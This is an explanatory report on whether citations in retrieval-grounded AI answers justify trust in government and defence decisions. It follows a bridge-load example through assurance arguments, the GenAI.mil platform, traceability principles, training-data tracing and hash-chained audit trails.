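# Trustworthy AI for government and defence decisions: verifiability, traceability and the limits of citations

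## AI systems that cite their sources in government and defence work

Governments and armed forces use AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language and cite the documents behind the answer. An official can ask about a regulation, a supply route or a claimant's file and within seconds receive a paragraph with numbered links to its sources, much like a footnoted staff paper. Suppliers and officials often present these references as the reason to trust the text. Whether they justify that trust depends first on how the system produces the text and the references.

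### Language models and their errors

The core of such a system is a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces an answer word by word. In training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the real continuation more probable. After a great many adjustments, the parameters reflect many things, from grammar and common facts to the usual layout of a military order. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its training alone, without consulting a document.

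To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks whether the text is true. For example, engineering reports contain thousands of sentences giving a bridge's load limit in tonnes, so a model trained on them can easily produce such a sentence about a minor bridge. Even if the training text mentioned that bridge only once, or never, the model still assigns some probability to 40, to 60 and to 70. The software may well pick one of these, and the sentence will read just as well if the number is wrong.

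Practitioners call such an output a hallucination. Developers can train a model to decline more often when its answer would be a guess, which reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes what these models generate as "convincing but not always correct". Parametric memory also goes out of date. For example, text from last year still describes a bridge as open if engineers closed it last month.

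### From the question to the cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds to use in its answer. RAG is one way of grounding a model, which means basing its answers on supplied documents or data rather than on its training alone.

This invented example shows the steps. A planner needs to know whether a 60-tonne vehicle can cross a certain bridge.

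1. The planner types the question. Before that day, the software has already cut the documents in the collection into passages, often of a few hundred words, and built an index of them.
2. The software searches the index. It may look for the words of the question, or it may turn both question and passages into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts of similar meaning have similar numbers, and look for the closest match. Many systems do both.
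3. It takes the handful of passages that score highest, numbers them, and places them in front of the model together with the question and an instruction to answer from these passages and to mark which one supports each statement.
4. The model writes its answer word by word, as before, except that the passages are now part of the text from which it predicts.
5. The answer appears with its citation markers, and the interface turns each marker into a link: "Yes, the bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]".

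Grounding helps because the model is far more likely to give a correct number when the passages contain it. However, the model can still draw on its parametric memory in the middle of a grounded answer. In one common design, the model generates the citation markers by the same prediction that produces its other words. In another, a separate program compares the finished answer with the passages and adds the markers afterwards. Neither method records where the sentence came from.

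The quality of the answers also depends on the collection. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes RAG as grounding answers in "trusted" data, and the quotation marks are its own. If the material is out of date or badly labelled, or an adversary has planted false documents in it, the model will give a bad answer in confident language. Web grounding follows the same steps but searches the open web instead of a closed library, so the organisation no longer controls what is in the collection.

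### The parts of a cited answer

Separate names for the things a cited answer connects are useful because a fault can be in any one of them or in the connection between two.

| Part | In the bridge example |
|---|---|
| Statement | The bridge is rated at 70 tonnes |
| Marker | The figure 2 in brackets after the statement |
| Passage | The row for this bridge in a table of load ratings |
| Document | The route survey that contains the table |
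| Original record | The engineer's inspection notes and load calculation, from which the compiler of the survey copied the figure |

A planner who clicks on the marker will normally reach the passage or the document. The original record behind it is often in another office's files, and the software may never have had access to it. The marker also covers only one of the answer's two claims, the rating, which comes from the survey. The model inferred the other claim, that this vehicle can cross (the "Yes"), from the rating and the weight in the question.

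With the marker in place, and the link working, any of the following could still be the case:

- The document behind the marker has nothing to do with this bridge, or the reference in it leads to a publication that does not exist.
- The passage gives 70 tonnes for another bridge of the same name, or only for a single vehicle at walking pace.
- The number came from parametric memory, and the marker points to a passage that happens to fit.
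- The survey is older than the flood that damaged one of the piers, or its compiler miscopied the engineer's figure.
- The rating is in US short tons, so that the limit is about 63.5 tonnes.
- The rating is right and the "Yes" is wrong, because the vehicle weighs more than 60 tonnes with fuel and ammunition aboard, or because the approach road will not bear it.
- The planner sees the marker, takes it as a good sign and never opens the survey.
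- After an accident, nobody can establish which version of the survey the search returned that morning.

### Drafting, decision support and automated decision

How much such a fault matters depends on whether people use the system for drafting, decision support or automated decisions. In drafting, the system produces text that a person edits and signs, such as a movement order written from the planner's own notes. In decision support, it supplies facts, analysis or a recommendation, and a person decides. The planner's question about the bridge and a caseworker's question about whether a claimant meets the residence rule for a benefit are both examples. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case, as when routing software uses the 70-tonne figure to send the convoy over the bridge.

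Drafting is the most familiar use. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* lists uses OpenAI has in mind for military staff, including preparing contracting material, reports and checklists. Pentagon officials have spoken with some pride about using AI to produce reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

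Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, gives the fullest list of decision-support uses in *Trust but Verify*. He sees language models moving from finding facts to synthesis and, increasingly, advice, and he goes through the US military's joint planning process stage by stage. A model could extract tasks and constraints from orders and intelligence documents, propose courses of action, simulate the opponent's response to each, and build the matrix a commander uses to compare them. It could also draft the annexes of the resulting order. Perry had completed the paper by May 2025 and describes these capabilities as being in development or deployment, so his list is better read as a set of intended uses than as a record of practice.

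MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a smaller example already in use, a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that answers US Army recruiters' questions from a curated set of approved procedures and guidance. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs. The recruiter still handles the application, but a wrong answer could lead the recruiter to mishandle it.

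In the same article, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, describes a hypothetical case. A user asks an AI system which units will struggle over the next 60 days and gives it maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. The system combines them into an assessment that no single document contained. Lee worries that the assessment may be more sensitive than any of the information that went into it. The case also poses a problem for citations, which could point to each source but not to a passage that contains the assessment.

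Some defence work is moving from AI that supports people towards AI that acts alone. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands US Army Cyber Command, is building what he calls an agent workforce, made up of AI systems that each carry out a series of steps by themselves. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he says that his staff consider for each task whether an agent may act alone or a human should check, and that for now a human remains in the loop for all of the work. The command intends to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable.

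The main subject here is decision support, where citations matter most because a person sees them while deciding whether to rely on the answer. When a decision is automated, nobody reads the citations at the time. Drafting is also relevant because one office's drafted summary is often the next office's evidence.

### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil to its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The platform provides commercial language models, starting with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model that Google Cloud (2025) said would go to 3 million people.

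In its launch announcement to the whole workforce, the War Department (2025) listed RAG and web grounding against Google Search among the product's advantages, saying they served "to ensure outputs are reliable and dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The announcement gave no error rate with or without grounding. A day later, Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an article from the department's news service, noted that the tool reminds users to double-check everything it provides. The two messages are compatible if grounding removes many errors but leaves enough to be worth checking for. But "ensure" implies more than that, and a user who took it literally would have little reason to heed the reminder.

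The platform has since added more sources and more models to search them with. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that by May 2026 users could have the model answer from documents they uploaded, as well as use web grounding and a "deep research" function. In June, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) began moving GAMECHANGER, its search engine for defence policy, into the platform. CDAO (2026) said the collection had more than 50,000 documents, with a trial version available immediately and the full service due later in the summer. GenAI.mil can therefore base an answer on a user's own files, an official library or the open web, and the citation markers may look much the same even though these sources differ greatly in authority.

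ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government followed on 31 August. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that users can now get a first, second and third opinion, but these may rest on the same evidence, since all three models may work from the same document. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defence official prefers Gemini for searching sources and ChatGPT for working on text. *Perilous Surrender*, from the opinion newsletter Savage Minds, says ChatGPT Mil has an offline search that supplies detailed citations. The Department of War did not mention such a function when it launched the product, so the claim needs better support. Anthropic's Claude was also on the department's original list, but Vincent reports that a dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept it off the platform.

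All of this concerns unclassified work. The three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's category for sensitive but unclassified data, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports plans to deploy models at higher classification levels. The department has a separate platform, the Maven Smart System, for battlefield awareness and command and control. But it describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and much of that is decision support. In October, Andrew Mapes, the second most senior official in the digital office, said that leaders expect every part of the department to share its data and that the data will inform decisions (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, 2026).

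Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users two months after the launch. CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million in May, the digital office more than 1.6 million in late June, and Edwards 1.7 million in early July. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes a September figure of more than 2 million users within a single week to a top defence official. The earlier official totals count everyone who had ever used the platform, so they are not directly comparable with the weekly figure.

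The totals also don't show how heavily people use the system. The 57 million prompts reported with the May count work out to about 44 per user since December, which suggests that many people use it only occasionally. None of these figures separates a prompt about a travel form from a question about a bridge, or shows how many answers included citations.

An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November the digital office became the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) points out that the new term does not mark a technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations unchanged.

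## What assurance means, and the argument that citations provide it

Anyone who offers citations as the reason to trust an answer is making a claim about assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use, based on evidence that others can examine. The phrase "justified confidence" comes from the international engineering standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. It also appears in the chapter title *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up.

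The Commission reasoned that leaders will not adopt AI systems that fail in unpredictable ways, and operators will not use them. It left officials to decide case by case how much confidence in the machine is enough. The standard partly answers that question. Under it, the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence they need. A planner who uses the software to find the route survey, and then reads the survey, depends on the software much less than one who sends a convoy over the bridge because the software answered "Yes".

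Under the standard, assurance always concerns a particular claim, which must be able to turn out true or false. The claim specifies a property, the limits that property should stay within, the conditions and the period. The War Department's promise of reliable outputs from GenAI.mil doesn't meet this description because it specifies no limits, conditions or period.

### Trust, testing, compliance and certification

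People can trust a system with or without good reason. The Commission notes that people over-trust machines in some settings and under-trust them in others. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system deserves trust, with the aim of "justified trust".

The standard lists testing as one source of evidence, along with inspections, simulations and audits. A planner can learn little from a good score on last year's bridge questions if the supplier has since replaced the model, so somebody still has to argue that the score supports the present use. The Commission also thought the methods agencies used to test older systems were insufficient for AI.

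Compliance means meeting a rule, and its value as evidence depends on what the rule requires. Software could meet a rule that every answer must include a citation and still cite the wrong source every time.

Certification is an organisation's formal statement that a product meets certain requirements. The War Department describes the tools on GenAI.mil as certified for Impact Level 5, but that certification covers data protection, not the accuracy of the tools' answers. Seekr, a company that sells AI to US agencies, offers a product called SeekrGuard, which the trade publication ExecutiveBiz describes as an evaluation and certification system. A buyer would need to know what such a certificate covers and who stands behind it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* accepts that firms developing AI can carry out assurance themselves, so a product described as assured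 may not have been checked by anyone outside the firm that developed it.

### An assurance case for the bridge

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the usual parts: the claim, the evidence, arguments that explain why the evidence bears on the claim, defeaters (doubts that could undo any of the other parts), and context (the conditions under which the claim should hold).

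Suppose a headquarters wants to let planners ask the system bridge questions. The headquarters could claim that over the next six months the system will wrongly answer "Yes" no more often than the staff do when they look up the answer by hand. The context is the division's own routes, the current version of the model and this year's route survey. For evidence, engineers ask the system and the staff the same past questions and check all the answers against their own calculations. The argument is that the comparison should hold in use because the past questions resemble the ones planners will ask and the engineers did not know which answers came from the system.

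Several defeaters are possible. Most of the past questions may have been about main roads, where the records are good. The supplier may have changed the model since the test. A flood may have damaged bridges since the survey.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the most capable AI models. It treats a claim, and every claim that rests on it, as unsupported until the team has dealt with any such doubt, or defeater, that affects it. The headquarters can refute the doubt about the model by confirming that planners have the version the engineers tested. If the doubt about main roads proves right, the headquarters has to change something, for instance by narrowing the claim to main roads. It may also openly accept some doubts as residual.

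*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each doubt, giving the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumption behind that judgement and the harm the doubt could do to the argument. If the headquarters dismisses the flood because it expects a dry season, a reviewer who reads that assumption will know to reopen the question when it rains. The paper also warns of superficial defeaters that inflate confidence. If a team lists doubts it knows it can answer, its case will look more rigorous than it is.

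People search for defeaters because those who set out only to prove a claim tend to notice mainly what supports it. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, an assurance case about safety.

### The citation argument in six premises

People who offer citations as a reason to trust an answer rarely explain the steps from citation to trust. The strongest form of this argument needs six premises, given here with what each would mean for the planner's answer, "Yes, the bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]".

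1. The cited source exists. There is a route survey, and the marker leads to it.
2. The source supports the statement. Read in context, the survey gives 70 tonnes for this bridge.
3. The statement came from the source. The model wrote "70 tonnes" because the passage in front of it gave that figure.
4. The source is accurate and current. The compiler of the survey copied the engineer's figure correctly, and the bridge has not deteriorated since.
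5. The cited statements together justify the conclusion. The rating, combined with whatever else the answer cites about the loaded vehicle and the approach road, is enough to support the "Yes".
6. Someone competent checks. A person who understands load ratings compares the answer with the survey before anyone acts on it.

Conclusion: the decision-maker may rely on the answer.

The standard calls an argument valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. *CoDefeater* points out that assurance arguments in practice tend to support a claim without making it certain. The citation argument is good by this looser measure, because a commander who knew that all six premises held would have about as much reason to rely on the answer as on a well-referenced paper from a careful staff officer.

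Unlike the headquarters' assurance case, which concerns the system and rests on a record of its performance, the citation argument concerns a single answer. If the argument works, each answer comes with its own grounds, and an agency could start using a system before anyone has measured how often it errs. But the premises must hold afresh for every answer, and a good citation in one answer is no evidence that the next answer's will be good.

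### Who argues this way

Suppliers make the boldest version of the argument. In November 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, announced that agencies could have the AI search product Perplexity for 25 cents each over 18 months (GSA, 2025). In the announcement, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, says that "cited, verifiable answers" will equip public servants to make "highly informed decisions". He doesn't mention whether the sources are accurate, whether the reasoning is sound or whether anyone checks the answers. GSA itself adds that the product "ensures every response is grounded in verifiable sources", but a source can be verifiable even if nobody has checked it.

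Other suppliers combine citations with human oversight. Derek Britton, Seekr's head of government business, wants every output to point to a specific record, rule or verified source, and wants a person to keep real authority to correct and overrule the system. According to ExecutiveBiz, he says this is how agencies can extend automation into more consequential work. His colleague John Chao makes a related case in GovLoop's *Why Trustworthy AI Is Not Good Enough*. He imagines an auditor asking a program manager how he reached a decision, and argues that "AI told me" is not an acceptable answer. Chao goes beyond citations by also proposing to link outputs to the model's training data.

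The IT company CGI, which sells to defence ministries, makes the most elaborate version of this argument. In what it calls verification-first AI, each recommendation comes with its sources and the results of checks, and each decision leaves a package of evidence showing what people knew and when. CGI calls the capabilities proven, but it describes its products as still "moving toward" attaching full evidence packages to recommendations. It gives no figures for how often the evidence supports the recommendation.

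Among officials, the team behind GOV.UK Chat, which answers the British public's questions from the government's website, has explained its reasoning most fully. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that because the tool draws on that site, the team can ensure that it always uses the latest guidance, and users "can trust the answer comes from government". These claims are premises 3 and 4. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) adds that the links under each answer go to the pages used to create it, so any major differences should be clear. Under the heading of human review, *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, says that users see which pages informed the answer and that the team encourages them to verify it. Premise 6 therefore depends on checks by members of the public who did not know the rule when they asked.

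But the team's conclusion is more modest than Perplexity's. When the tool launched in May 2026, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) said that the tool does not attempt to give advice and tells users when to check the original guidance. That presents the answer as a starting point, and a citation needs to provide much less assurance if the reader is going to open the page anyway.

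Intelligence agencies took an early interest in chatbots that cite their sources. In 2023 Randy Nixon, then director of the CIA's Open-Source Enterprise, promised a chatbot whose answers would be "also sourced", as Popular Science reported in *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*. In *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis* (2023), Gleeson, a former CIA strategy director writing in a personal capacity, says that the sourcing behind an assertion matters to an analyst as much as the answer. He complained that users of the chatbots of the time were expected to trust the answers and had no chance to verify them. He wanted to see both what a system had read and how it weighed that information, so a list of sources would meet only part of his demand.

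### What citations add

Compared with the same answer without a citation, a cited answer is plainly better in two ways.

Citations make answers quicker to check. A planner who reads only that the bridge can take 70 tonnes has to work out which of thousands of documents would confirm it, and may give up. With a working link, the same check can take a minute. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that users appreciated the features that make it easy to double-check answers at source. The UK team also says openly that the tool can make mistakes.

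Citations also help people locate an error. If the answer gives 70 tonnes and the survey gives 50, the error is in the retrieval or the writing, and the software's owners need to know. If the survey also gives 70 but the engineer's notes give 50, the error is in the survey, and correcting the survey will improve every later answer that draws on it. With an uncited answer, the planner would know only that the number was wrong.

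Neither benefit requires all six premises to be true. A citation to the wrong bridge is still useful to a planner who opens it, because it exposes the mistake. It is therefore much easier to argue that citations help people check an answer than that they justify relying on it. Suppliers often move from the first claim to the second as if they were the same.

### The disputed third premise, and the need for traceability

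The argument may not need premise 3. If the survey exists, gives 70 tonnes for this bridge and is correct, the planner has a good figure, even if the model produced it from parametric memory and the software found the survey afterwards. Human authors also write sentences from memory and look up the reference later.

The best reason to keep the premise is that a busy reader may check only some of the statements. A planner who opens three of twenty sources and finds that they support the statements citing them will be inclined to accept the other seventeen. That inference is reasonable if the model took all twenty statements from their sources. It is much weaker if the model wrote from memory and the software then looked for documents that fitted, because finding a good match for three statements is little evidence that it found one for the rest. The premise also matters wherever people are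 owed the real reason for a decision, such as when an office refuses someone a benefit.

GOV.UK Chat's statement that its links go to the pages it "used" can easily lead readers to assume, without noticing, that the answer came from those pages. A record of the pages the software gave the model doesn't show whether a given sentence came from them.

Checking any of the six premises properly requires some traceability, meaning a record of the steps that lead from an output back to the data, system version and people behind it. Suppose the model answers in the morning, the surveyors correct the route survey at noon, and a checker follows the link at two. She will be comparing the answer with a text the model never had, and she could easily blame the model for an error in the old survey. To judge whether the source supports the statement, she needs the passage as it stood that morning. To find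 out where the statement came from, she needs at least a list of the passages the search returned and the version of the model that read them. To judge accuracy, she needs to know who compiled the survey and from which inspection, and to judge the "Yes", she needs the vehicle weight that the planner typed. Even premise 6 depends on records, because a commander who was not in the room can learn only from a record whether anyone competent opened the survey.

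In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff at the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask, as a research question, how anyone can verify that a language model's work meets the intelligence community's standards, including traceability to underlying sources.

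## Traceability to source data and how it is audited

Anyone who wants to verify traceability, as the 55th Wing's intelligence staff do, needs records made at the time. An engineer who knows the region could probably guess where the figure of 70 tonnes came from, but an investigator cannot check a guess. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which describes traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established among two or more logical ...". So traceability can be partial, and the planner's answer may be traceable to the route survey but no further.

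### Provenance, lineage, explainability and reproducibility

Provenance is where a piece of data came from, and lineage is the record of what people and software did to it afterwards. The Cipher Brief makes the same distinction and recommends that national security organisations treat both as core requirements. The provenance of the 70-tonne figure is the engineer's inspection. Its lineage includes the compiler copying it, any conversion between short tons and tonnes, and the software splitting the survey into passages. Both can be complete, but the answer still can't be traced because nobody kept a list of the passages the search returned that morning.

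Singh, Cobbe and Norval work with a wider idea, decision provenance, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises. They consider inspecting the model alone too narrow, and want to trace a decision's inputs, its nature and its knock-on effects across organisations. The knock-on effects matter for the bridge because other offices may have based their own routes on the first planner's answer.

Explainability concerns how a system works. In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Emelia Probasco (2022) quotes draft definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define an explanation as a representation of the mechanisms underlying an algorithm's operation, and interpretability as what the output means for the purpose at hand. An investigator could use a perfect log of the planner's query to find the source table,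 but the log would not show why the model took 70 from one row and not 50 from the row below.

Reproducibility means that repeating the process gives the same output. Software can fix the seed, the number used to generate its random choices between possible next words. But Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee that the supplier still runs the same version of the model. If a system answers "Yes" a hundred times and nobody knows on what basis, the answer is reproducible but not traceable. If the supplier has withdrawn the model but the log is intact, an earlier answer can still be traced, though nobody can reproduce it.

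Azarang distinguishes traceability from what he calls justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to support the next step. For example, a headquarters could document every step in its decision to send a convoy over an unsafe bridge.

### The US and NATO principles

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, lists "traceable" as one of five principles. The department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

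NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability". It commits NATO and its members to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle also covers verification, assessment and validation mechanisms run by NATO or its members.

The American text is mainly about what people must understand, though it also mentions data sources and uses the word "auditable". The NATO text is about the applications and adds a requirement that someone check them, which the American wording leaves to a separate principle on reliability. Neither text requires an agency to trace a particular answer to a particular record. An agency with well-trained users and thorough design documents could claim to satisfy both and still be unable to find out which survey the planner's answer relied on.

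Probasco considers the American principle much more demanding than transparency, because it requires the department to ensure that users understand what they are using. She also argues that nobody can hold a person accountable for an outcome without a clear record of the events that led to it, but she does not specify what that record should include.

NATO reaffirmed its principles when it revised the strategy, but the American principles have become less prominent. Defense One (2026) called them "conspicuously absent" when discussing the department's January 2026 AI strategy, and the 2020 announcement is now in the historical collection of the department's website.

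### Five links behind one answer

Five links connect the planner's answer, "Yes, the bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]", to its source data, and each can fail independently.

The citation marker connects the statement to a passage only if it leads to the row for this bridge, rather than to a 200-page survey. The "Yes" has to be traceable to both the bridge's rating and the vehicle's weight. The record also has to include the passages the model did not cite, since one of them may have contradicted the answer. Even then, finding out whether the cited passage shaped the sentence takes an experiment, such as removing the passage and asking the question again.

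The passage is then traced to a specific version of the document. Surveyors correct surveys, so a file name such as "route survey, current" will lead to a different text next month. Azarang warns that a name can stop matching the thing it labels. A hash avoids this problem. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from the entire contents of a file, so the same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one.

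Tracing a figure from the survey back to the engineer's notes happens outside the AI system. If whoever compiled the survey did not record which inspection each figure came from, no software the headquarters buys later can restore the connection. Surveys also reuse figures from older surveys, so the trail may end at a table whose source nobody knows.

Another link connects the answer to the system that produced it, which includes more than the model. Azarang lists seven components that can change independently, including the model version, the instructions, the search configuration and the tools the model can call. For example, if a technician reduces the number of passages the search returns from eight to five, the row for this bridge may drop out, and the model will answer from something else. The record must therefore cover the planner's question, the hidden instructions the software adds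 to it, and the search settings.

Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that organisations use to release software and run AI systems. None of them, by default, recorded a hash identifying the combination of model version, instructions, tools and search settings. Of the 27 platforms built for serving models or running agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers by default, which helps but still leaves the auditor dependent on names. The survey is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only what suppliers document. It also covers only default behaviour, so an agency could still build the missing record itself.

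Finally, the decision must be traceable to a person with the authority to make it. Azarang's test for releasing software also applies here. It requires that the approval cover what actually happened, come from someone entitled to give it, and occur in the right order relative to the evidence. If the duty officer approved the crossing at 09:20 and first opened the survey at 09:40, the survey was not the basis for the approval.

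### Tracing an answer to training data

When a model answers from parametric memory, the source has to be traced in its training text. John Chao of Seekr has proposed linking outputs to training data, and the public tool *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) comes close to doing so. It searches all the data that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo models. For the largest model, this is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

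The software finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and to contain uncommon words. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch it keeps, then ranks all the documents by how well their wording fits the question and the answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the developers sorted the index in advance. Users can open a matching document and often find the web page it came from, which helps them check facts.

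Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. Suppose the model writes that a bridge is rated at 70 tonnes, and the tool finds the same words in a report on a bridge in another country. If the developers had retrained the model without that report, it might well have written the same sentence, because thousands of other reports use the phrase. Influence depends on what the model would have written without the document, which a text search cannot test. The search can also miss the document that mattered, because it finds no match if the model learned the rating from a table or a differently worded sentence.

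*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the second problem in computer code. The researchers renamed variables and functions, and each change interrupted a word-for-word match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, only short fragments still matched. Many documents shared those fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first.

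Other methods are designed to identify causes. Influence functions use the model's internal calculations to estimate which training examples affected an output, but Liu and colleagues consider that they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) addresses fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. Its test uses a controlled setting in which researchers train a model further on a known set of abstracts and consider only the facts that it got wrong before and gets right afterwards. An agency using a commercial model lacks this setting and usually has no access to the training text, which suppliers tend to treat as proprietary.

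### What the log must hold

For a system that answers from documents, an auditor needs at least the following for each answer.

| Link | Contents of the log |
|---|---|
| Statement to passage | The full answer with its markers, and the exact text of every passage the search returned |
| Passage to document version | The document's identifier, version and hash, the place of the passage in it, and the time of retrieval |
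| Document to original record | A reference to the record, and who copied or converted the figure, and when |
| Output to system | The model version, the user's question, the hidden instructions, the search settings, the version of the index, and the seed |
| Decision to person | The name and role of whoever decided, the time, the reasons, any conditions, and the answer as that person saw it |

The items are of little use unless something connects them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for this called PROV. Its core specification, *Prov-dm*, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". PROV builds its records from three types of item:

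- An entity is a thing, such as the survey, the passage, the answer or the movement order.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as compiling the survey, searching the index or approving the crossing.
- An agent is whoever bears responsibility, such as the engineer, the compiler, the duty officer or the headquarters.

In these terms, the search used the survey and generated a list of passages, and the model's writing step used that list and generated the answer. The movement order derives from the answer, and the duty officer is responsible for the approval. An auditor can follow these relations backwards from the order to the survey, or forwards from the survey to every order that depends on it.

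An entity in PROV has "some fixed aspects", so a record can treat each version of a source as a separate entity. The survey before the noon correction can be one entity, and the corrected survey can be another, derived from the first. The record can then connect the planner's answer to the earlier version, even if the link on the screen now opens the corrected one.

A valid PROV record can still be incorrect. The documentation of prov, a software library for the model, stresses that PROV describes provenance "as asserted". Two people may give conflicting accounts of the same event, and both will be valid PROV. An auditor therefore wants to know who made each assertion, and whether that person or program was in a position to know.

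### A design for an audit trail

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers a detailed design for such a log. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the bank investigates months later, it needs to know which version was live and who approved it, but the answers are scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails. The design has three layers, called capture, store and use.

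In the capture layer, small programs add an entry to the log whenever something relevant happens. During development, they record the start of further training, each evaluation and each saved version of the model. During deployment, they record when a version goes live, which users can reach it, and every change to the prompts or search settings. Once the system is in use, they record data about each request and response, as well as incidents, signs that the system's behaviour is drifting, and each time a safety filter intervenes.

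Staff record their decisions in the same log. They can enter an approval, a risk waiver (permission to depart from a normal control) or an attestation (a formal statement, such as that an evaluation was complete). Each entry includes the person responsible, the reasons and the scope. Ojewale and colleagues include these entries because developers' existing tools tend to track technical changes but omit who authorised them. An organisation can also set rules across entries, for example that no version may go live without an approval.

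To protect privacy and save space, the log can hold hashes and redacted summaries of requests and responses, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. Auditors need the fuller logs to check citations, because a hash can only confirm that a surviving copy of a passage is genuine and cannot be used to recover the text. If the headquarters deletes the fuller logs after 90 days, an auditor may later be able to prove that an answer existed without being able to read it.

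The store layer is append-only, so programs can add entries but not change or remove them. An administrator may be able to get round that restriction, so the design also links the entries in a hash chain. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, search returns version 3 of the survey | none | a41f |
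| 2 | 09:02, model answers "Yes, the bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]" | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 09:20, duty officer approves the crossing | 7c09 | e2d5 |

After an accident, someone changes entry 1 to make it look as if the search had returned version 4, which included a flood warning. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 1 now gets 58b3, but the log still has a41f, both in entry 1 and in entry 2. If the culprit replaces both with 58b3, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3.

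Someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute every hash after it, or delete the last few entries, and the remaining chain would look intact. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest digital signatures and registering the log with an outside timestamping service. A headquarters could do something similar by sending its latest hash to an inspector's office every evening. If anyone later rewrote that day's entries, the chain would no longer match the hash the inspector holds.

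With those precautions, the log can show that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the entries were true when written. If the compiler of the survey miscopied the engineer's figure, or the supplier's software reported the wrong model version, the chain will preserve the mistake. Azarang describes one system whose release manifest had correct hashes throughout, even though the release name in it had been wrong for twelve consecutive releases. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another.

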